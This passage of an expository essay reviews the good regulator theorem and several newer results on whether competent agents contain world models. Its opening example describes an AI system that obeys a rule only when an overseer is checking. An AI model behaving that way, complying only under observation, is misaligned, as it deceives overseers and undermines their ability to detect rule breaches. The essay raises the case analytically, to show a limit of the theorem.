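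But even if the overseers are part of the regulated system, the theorem does not imply that the AI system has any information about them. Suppose an overseer checks one action in ten at random and penalises any breach of a rule. The state S is whether the overseer is checking, and the outcome Z is whether a penalty follows. A system that always obeys the rule is never penalised, and neither is one that obeys only when the overseer is checking, so both leave 0 bits of entropy in Z. Both are therefore optimal, and both count as models of the overseer under the 1970 definition. Yet the first system's actions carry no information about the overseer, while the second system's reveal every check, which is 0.47 bits per action. The theorem does not distinguish the obedient system from the deceptive one, though an overseer would want to know which is which.

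In Wentworth's version, what the systems store would depend on the tasks they might face later. An optimal system with a minimal memory would keep nothing about the overseer's habits unless some later task made them relevant. If a task rewarded predicting the next check, the system would have to keep whatever its observations revealed about when that check would come.

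## Newer theorems that support parts of the stronger claim

Four results from 2024 and 2025 support parts of the internal-model reading, so a writer who needs that reading no longer has to depend on the title of the 1970 paper. In two of them, researchers at Google DeepMind recover a model of the environment from an agent's choices. Both require the agent to do more than keep one outcome steady, as does Wentworth's repair of the theorem, which varied the task so that the regulator had to hold a model in memory.

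### Coping with changes to the environment

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision after observing part of its environment. The environment is a set of variables linked by cause and effect. The agent's utility depends on its decision and on some of these variables, which the decision must not affect. The 1970 theorem has a similar restriction. For example, the school caretaker sets the boiler but can't change the weather.

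Someone then changes the environment by forcing a variable to a fixed value or altering it in some other way that does not depend on the other variables. Several such changes can also occur at random with known probabilities. The agent knows which change or mixture applies but has no chance to practise under it. Its regret is the gap between its average utility and the best possible average.

Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent has no regret under any of these changes, the causal relationships among all the variables that affect the utility, and their probabilities, can be worked out from its decisions. This includes variables the agent never observes. If the agent has a little regret, the recovered model is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and it may omit weak causal links. The theorem covers almost all environments in which the best decision depends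 on how likely the different conditions are. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much the utility varies but never its average.

The proof works by finding the mixtures of changes at which the agent's decision switches. For example, a groundsman decides each evening whether to cover a cricket pitch. Covering it gains 3 points if it rains and loses 1 if it stays dry, so he should cover it when the chance of rain is above 25%. It rains one night in ten, and the barometer usually falls beforehand. One evening somebody holds the needle at "low" by hand and tells him so. The reading no longer depends on the weather, so the chance of rain is still 10% and he should leave the pitch uncovered.

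Suppose an aircraft can also force rain with probability q. If p is the chance of rain without the aircraft, the total chance is q + (1 − q)p. We can use this to work out what p the groundsman is acting on. If he starts covering the pitch at q = 1/6, he must be acting on p = 0.1, because that brings the total to 25%, the chance at which he covers it. If p is the same when somebody holds the needle at "high", the needle does not influence the rain. The full proof extends this method to the other variables.

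Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 simulated environments, each with two hidden variables, and measured how its errors depended on the agent's regret. They also proved a converse, that a good enough causal model is sufficient for low-regret decisions under such changes.

Unlike the 1970 proof, this theorem supports the step from full information to hidden variables and the step from a correspondence of states to a model of causes, but only for agents that cope with a very wide range of changes. The school caretaker with his card is not such an agent. Anyone who cites the theorem in a claim about an animal or a company therefore needs evidence that the animal or company regulates well in familiar conditions and also adapts to new ones without retraining.

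Richens and Everitt describe the 1970 result accurately and write that "some imagination is needed" to draw the usual lesson from it. They offer their own theorem as a "more precise, causal good regulator theorem".

### Achieving goals that take many steps

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one. In each state, an action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

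The agent need not be optimal. It has a maximum failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who knows how such an agent chooses its actions can calculate an estimate p̂ of each transition probability p, with an error of at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

They call the full set of estimates a world model.

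The estimates come from offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner gets over a raised door sill on 30% of its attempts, and an onlooker wants to estimate this rate. The robot is given ten attempts and a goal it can meet in two ways. It can beep first and then get over the sill at most k times, or flash a light first and then get over it more than k times. Its first action shows which option it has chosen.

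For k = 2, "more than two" has a probability of 0.62, so an optimal robot flashes its light. For k = 3, "at most three" has a probability of 0.65, so it beeps. The robot switches at 3 out of 10, so the onlooker estimates p̂ = 0.3. To recover the whole model, the onlooker repeats the test for every combination of state, action and next state.

A less competent robot yields a less precise estimate. If δ = 0.5, the robot may switch anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4, so the estimate falls between 0.2 and 0.4. A goal of ten attempts, with a return to the sill each time, has a depth of 21, and the bound allows an error of about 0.20 at that depth. To guarantee an error of at most 0.02, the robot would have to be equally competent at goals of depth 2,101.

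The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling downstairs when it passes the landing. Even an optimal robot offered 50 attempts would always bet on "at most zero" falls, so the onlooker would estimate the probability as 0. Richens and colleagues point out that agents with limited foresight or competence need not learn such unlikely transitions. Serious accidents are often rare, so someone using the recovered model to check an AI system's plans may miss them.

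### A test with imperfect agents

No real agent is likely to meet a fixed standard on every goal up to a given depth, so Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on agents that fell short of that standard. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which most transitions were impossible. They then trained agents on records of what happened when actions were chosen at random. Agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. The researchers repeated the training ten times with different records of the same length.

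Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average success was within 4% of the best possible, so quadrupling n about halved the error. This is encouraging evidence that average competence is enough, but the environment had only 20 states and 5 actions, which gives 2,000 probabilities to estimate. A robot in a real house would have vastly more.

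### Agents with only short-term goals

The theorem does not cover agents whose goals concern only the next step, and Richens and colleagues prove that this exception is unavoidable. They construct a short-sighted agent that is optimal whatever the value of a given transition probability, so nobody can infer that probability from its behaviour. For example, a robot whose only goal is to be in the kitchen one step from now just has to identify the action most likely to get it there. It makes the same choice whether the two best actions succeed 90% and 10% of the time or 60% and 50%.

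Conant and Ashby's regulator is short-sighted in this sense, since it sees a state and takes an action, and the outcome follows at once. It also has only one goal. The 2025 theorem supports a claim about agents that can pursue many long-term goals, so it does not show that the 1970 title is true of the kind of regulator Conant and Ashby studied.

### What "contain" means in the 2025 title

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the agent is competent, because an agent that always picks the likelier side of a bet reveals the odds through its choices. Richens and colleagues note that their proof requires competence on only n either-or goals for each estimate, rather than on every goal up to depth n. But these goals are unusual, and a household robot might be excellent at cleaning yet very bad at judging whether it will probably cross a sill more than three times in ten tries. A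 developer who wanted to rely on the theorem would have to test the robot on such choices as well as on its chores.

The recovery procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it can be used on an AI system whose internal workings are secret, but it can't show where the agent "contains" the model or what form the model takes. A lookup table, like the one in the noughts-and-crosses program, would pass the test if it listed the right action for every goal and history. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove that the agent's choices encode a model, but don't show that the agent uses it to plan or what the agent knows.

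They add that a network's choices depend on its activations, so the activations must encode the model too. This is correct, but an inspector might have to run the network through thousands of hypothetical goals to extract the model. The theorem does not guarantee the simple readout that Li and colleagues require.

The theorem does support the step from a correspondence of states to a model of dynamics. The model consists of transition probabilities, so one can use it to predict the results of any plan. It does not reveal causal links between variables that change at the same time. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one.

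Richens and colleagues also argue that AI designers have "no model-free path" to general agents, since any agent that becomes competent enough will have learned a model anyway. They are replying to researchers who have hoped to avoid the difficulty of modelling the world by training agents that never learn an explicit model. Their argument is much better than the one Conant and Ashby gave the designer of an airport regulator. However, the newer theorem relates finished agents to their environments. It implies that training must supply the information in a world model, but it does not settle whether the designer should build the model first or let it develop through trial and error.

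Their verdict on Conant and Ashby is harsher than the 2024 paper's. They do not regard a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model, because it could assign the same action to every state, as the stuck lever does. They are right about that, but they also write that an agent which minimises entropy "must have a deterministic policy". The regulator that tossed a coin between r1 and r3 was optimal and did not have one.

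Their theorem still assumes that the agent sees the complete state and never acts at random, which makes it hard to apply to brains. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) drops both assumptions. It also proves that less general agents contain enough information for someone to compute a model of the environment. A neuroscientist who wants to replace the 1970 citation would do better to start with this paper, but would still have to show that the animal in question is competent at a suitable range of goals.

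### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues come closest to supporting the 1970 title's claim about "every" good regulator. They drop entropy and return to something like Sommerhoff's set of good events. The agent and its environment change in discrete steps without randomness. Let X be the set of the agent's possible states, Y the set of the environment's, and G the set of good combinations of the two. A regulating set R is a non-empty subset of G that the system never leaves once it is inside. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists.

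A room thermostat meets this definition, although it works by error control, which Conant and Ashby set aside. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off when the room reaches 21 °C and on when it falls to 19 °C. If the good temperatures are 19, 20 and 21 °C, the regulating set contains four combinations, which the system cycles through forever: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20.

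An observer can now attribute beliefs to the thermostat with the belief map

ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }.

When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and when it is off, that the room is at 20 or 21 °C. These attributed beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knew that the room was at 19 or 20 °C and had just heated it would expect 20 or 21 °C. If the sensor then reported 21 °C, that person would rule out 20 °C. The thermostat switches to its "off" state, and its attributed belief becomes 20 or 21 °C. Virgo and colleagues allow beliefs to become vaguer than the evidence requires, so the thermostat may "forget" the exact temperature.

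The theorem is that the beliefs update consistently if and only if the system never leaves the regulating set R. The proof is short because ψ contains the same information as R, grouped by the agent's state. The theorem therefore needs very few assumptions, but it adds little to what the observer already knew. The observer supplies the rules for how the room warms and cools, and would attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat if they chose a different regulating set.

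The attributed model can be very simple. A doorstop has a single state, so ψ assigns it one belief, that the door is somewhere in the regulating set. This belief stays the same however complicated the behaviour of the door and its surroundings. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see no need to take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects, and whose attributed beliefs would change as the case progressed. Most of the simple robots and organisms they have in mind lie in between, but the theorem gives no way to measure how far a given system is from the doorstop.

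The definition of a good regulator is also permissive, because it requires only that regulation succeed from some starting point. If the task is to keep a pole upright, an agent that does nothing counts as a good regulator, because a perfectly balanced pole stays up when nothing disturbs it, but the slightest draught would knock it over. The internal model principle excludes such cases by requiring robustness.

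The theorem allows for an agent that can't see its whole environment. It also supplies a link between body and environment that is missing from Conant and Ashby's argument about the brain, because the good states may be states of the agent itself while the beliefs are about its surroundings. A biologist can therefore cite it for the claim that one can interpret any good regulator of its own body as having beliefs about the outside world.

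### Information shared by regulator and world

Ruffini treats the world W and the regulator R as computer programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps. His measure of complexity, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A thousand zeros have a low complexity, because a very short program can print them, whereas a record of a thousand coin tosses usually needs about a thousand bits. The information that the world and the regulator share is

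M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R),

which is the number of bits one saves by describing the two together. By Ruffini's definition, the regulator contains a model of the world if M is positive. This does not require any part of the regulator to behave like the world.

He measures regulation by running the world with the regulator on and again with it off. The gap Δ is the complexity of the unregulated output minus that of the regulated output. He then assigns every program a prior probability that halves with each extra bit of length. Given the regulated output x, the probability of any particular world and regulator satisfies

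P(W,R | x) ≤ C · 2^M · 2^(−Δ),

where C is a constant. Ruffini concludes that a large gap makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator and the world share little information.

He reasons that the world must be at least about as complex as its unregulated output, because its program can produce that output. But a simple regulated output suggests that the world and the regulator have a short joint program. He argues that if the world is complex, this is possible only if the two have a lot in common.

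The conclusion goes further than this reasoning allows, because a joint description can't be much shorter than the description of the world alone. Suppose a radio plays noise with a complexity of 1,000 bits, and the regulator holds down the mute button. If silence takes 10 bits to describe, the gap is 990 bits. But a program for holding down a button might take 10 bits too, and two things can't share more information than the simpler one contains. Then M is at most about 10 bits, however complex the noise is.

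The inequality still holds for this pair. A noisy radio with a mute device is a very improbable explanation of the silence alone, compared with a radio that makes no sound. But every explanation that also accounts for the noise includes a world of about 1,000 bits, so all of them were very improbable in advance. Among these, a regulator that shared hundreds of bits with the radio would have no great advantage over the mute device. Ruffini's formula does not make this comparison because, as he explains, he uses the unregulated run only to set a minimum for the world's complexity.

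Ruffini acknowledges related limits. In an appendix, he constructs a world that switches to a simple output when it receives a certain signal from a regulator, even though the two share almost no information. He considers such cases rare, though off switches are a common example. K also cannot be computed in general. Ruffini suggests using file-compression software instead, but this gives only upper bounds on the two complexities, so the gap calculated from them may be too large or too small. A researcher could still use the gap to measure how far a regulator simplifies its world's output, but showing that the regulator has a model requires a separate estimate of M.

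### The four results compared

These papers use "model" in four different senses. This ambiguity is common in AI research. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use "world model" for anything from a predictor of an environment's dynamics to a video generator.

| | What the agent can observe | What "model" means | Does it cover every good regulator? | Must the model be located inside the agent? |
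|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | Part of the environment, and which change has occurred | Causal links and their probabilities | No, only agents that cope with many changes | No, it is recoverable from decisions |
| Richens and colleagues | The full state | Transition probabilities | No, only agents competent at many multi-step goals | No, it is recoverable from choices of action |
| Virgo and colleagues | Whatever its sensors report | Beliefs that update consistently | Yes, but the beliefs may be trivial | No, an observer attributes it |
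| Ruffini | Signals from the world | Information shared with the world | No, the claim is about probability, and a mute button is an exception | No, it is a relation between two programs |

The strongest entries in different rows can't be combined into one claim. Virgo and colleagues' theorem covers every good regulator, as they define the term, and Richens and colleagues' theorem yields a model that predicts the effects of actions. Together, the theorems don't establish that every good regulator has a predictive model, because the doorstop meets the conditions of the first but not those of the second.
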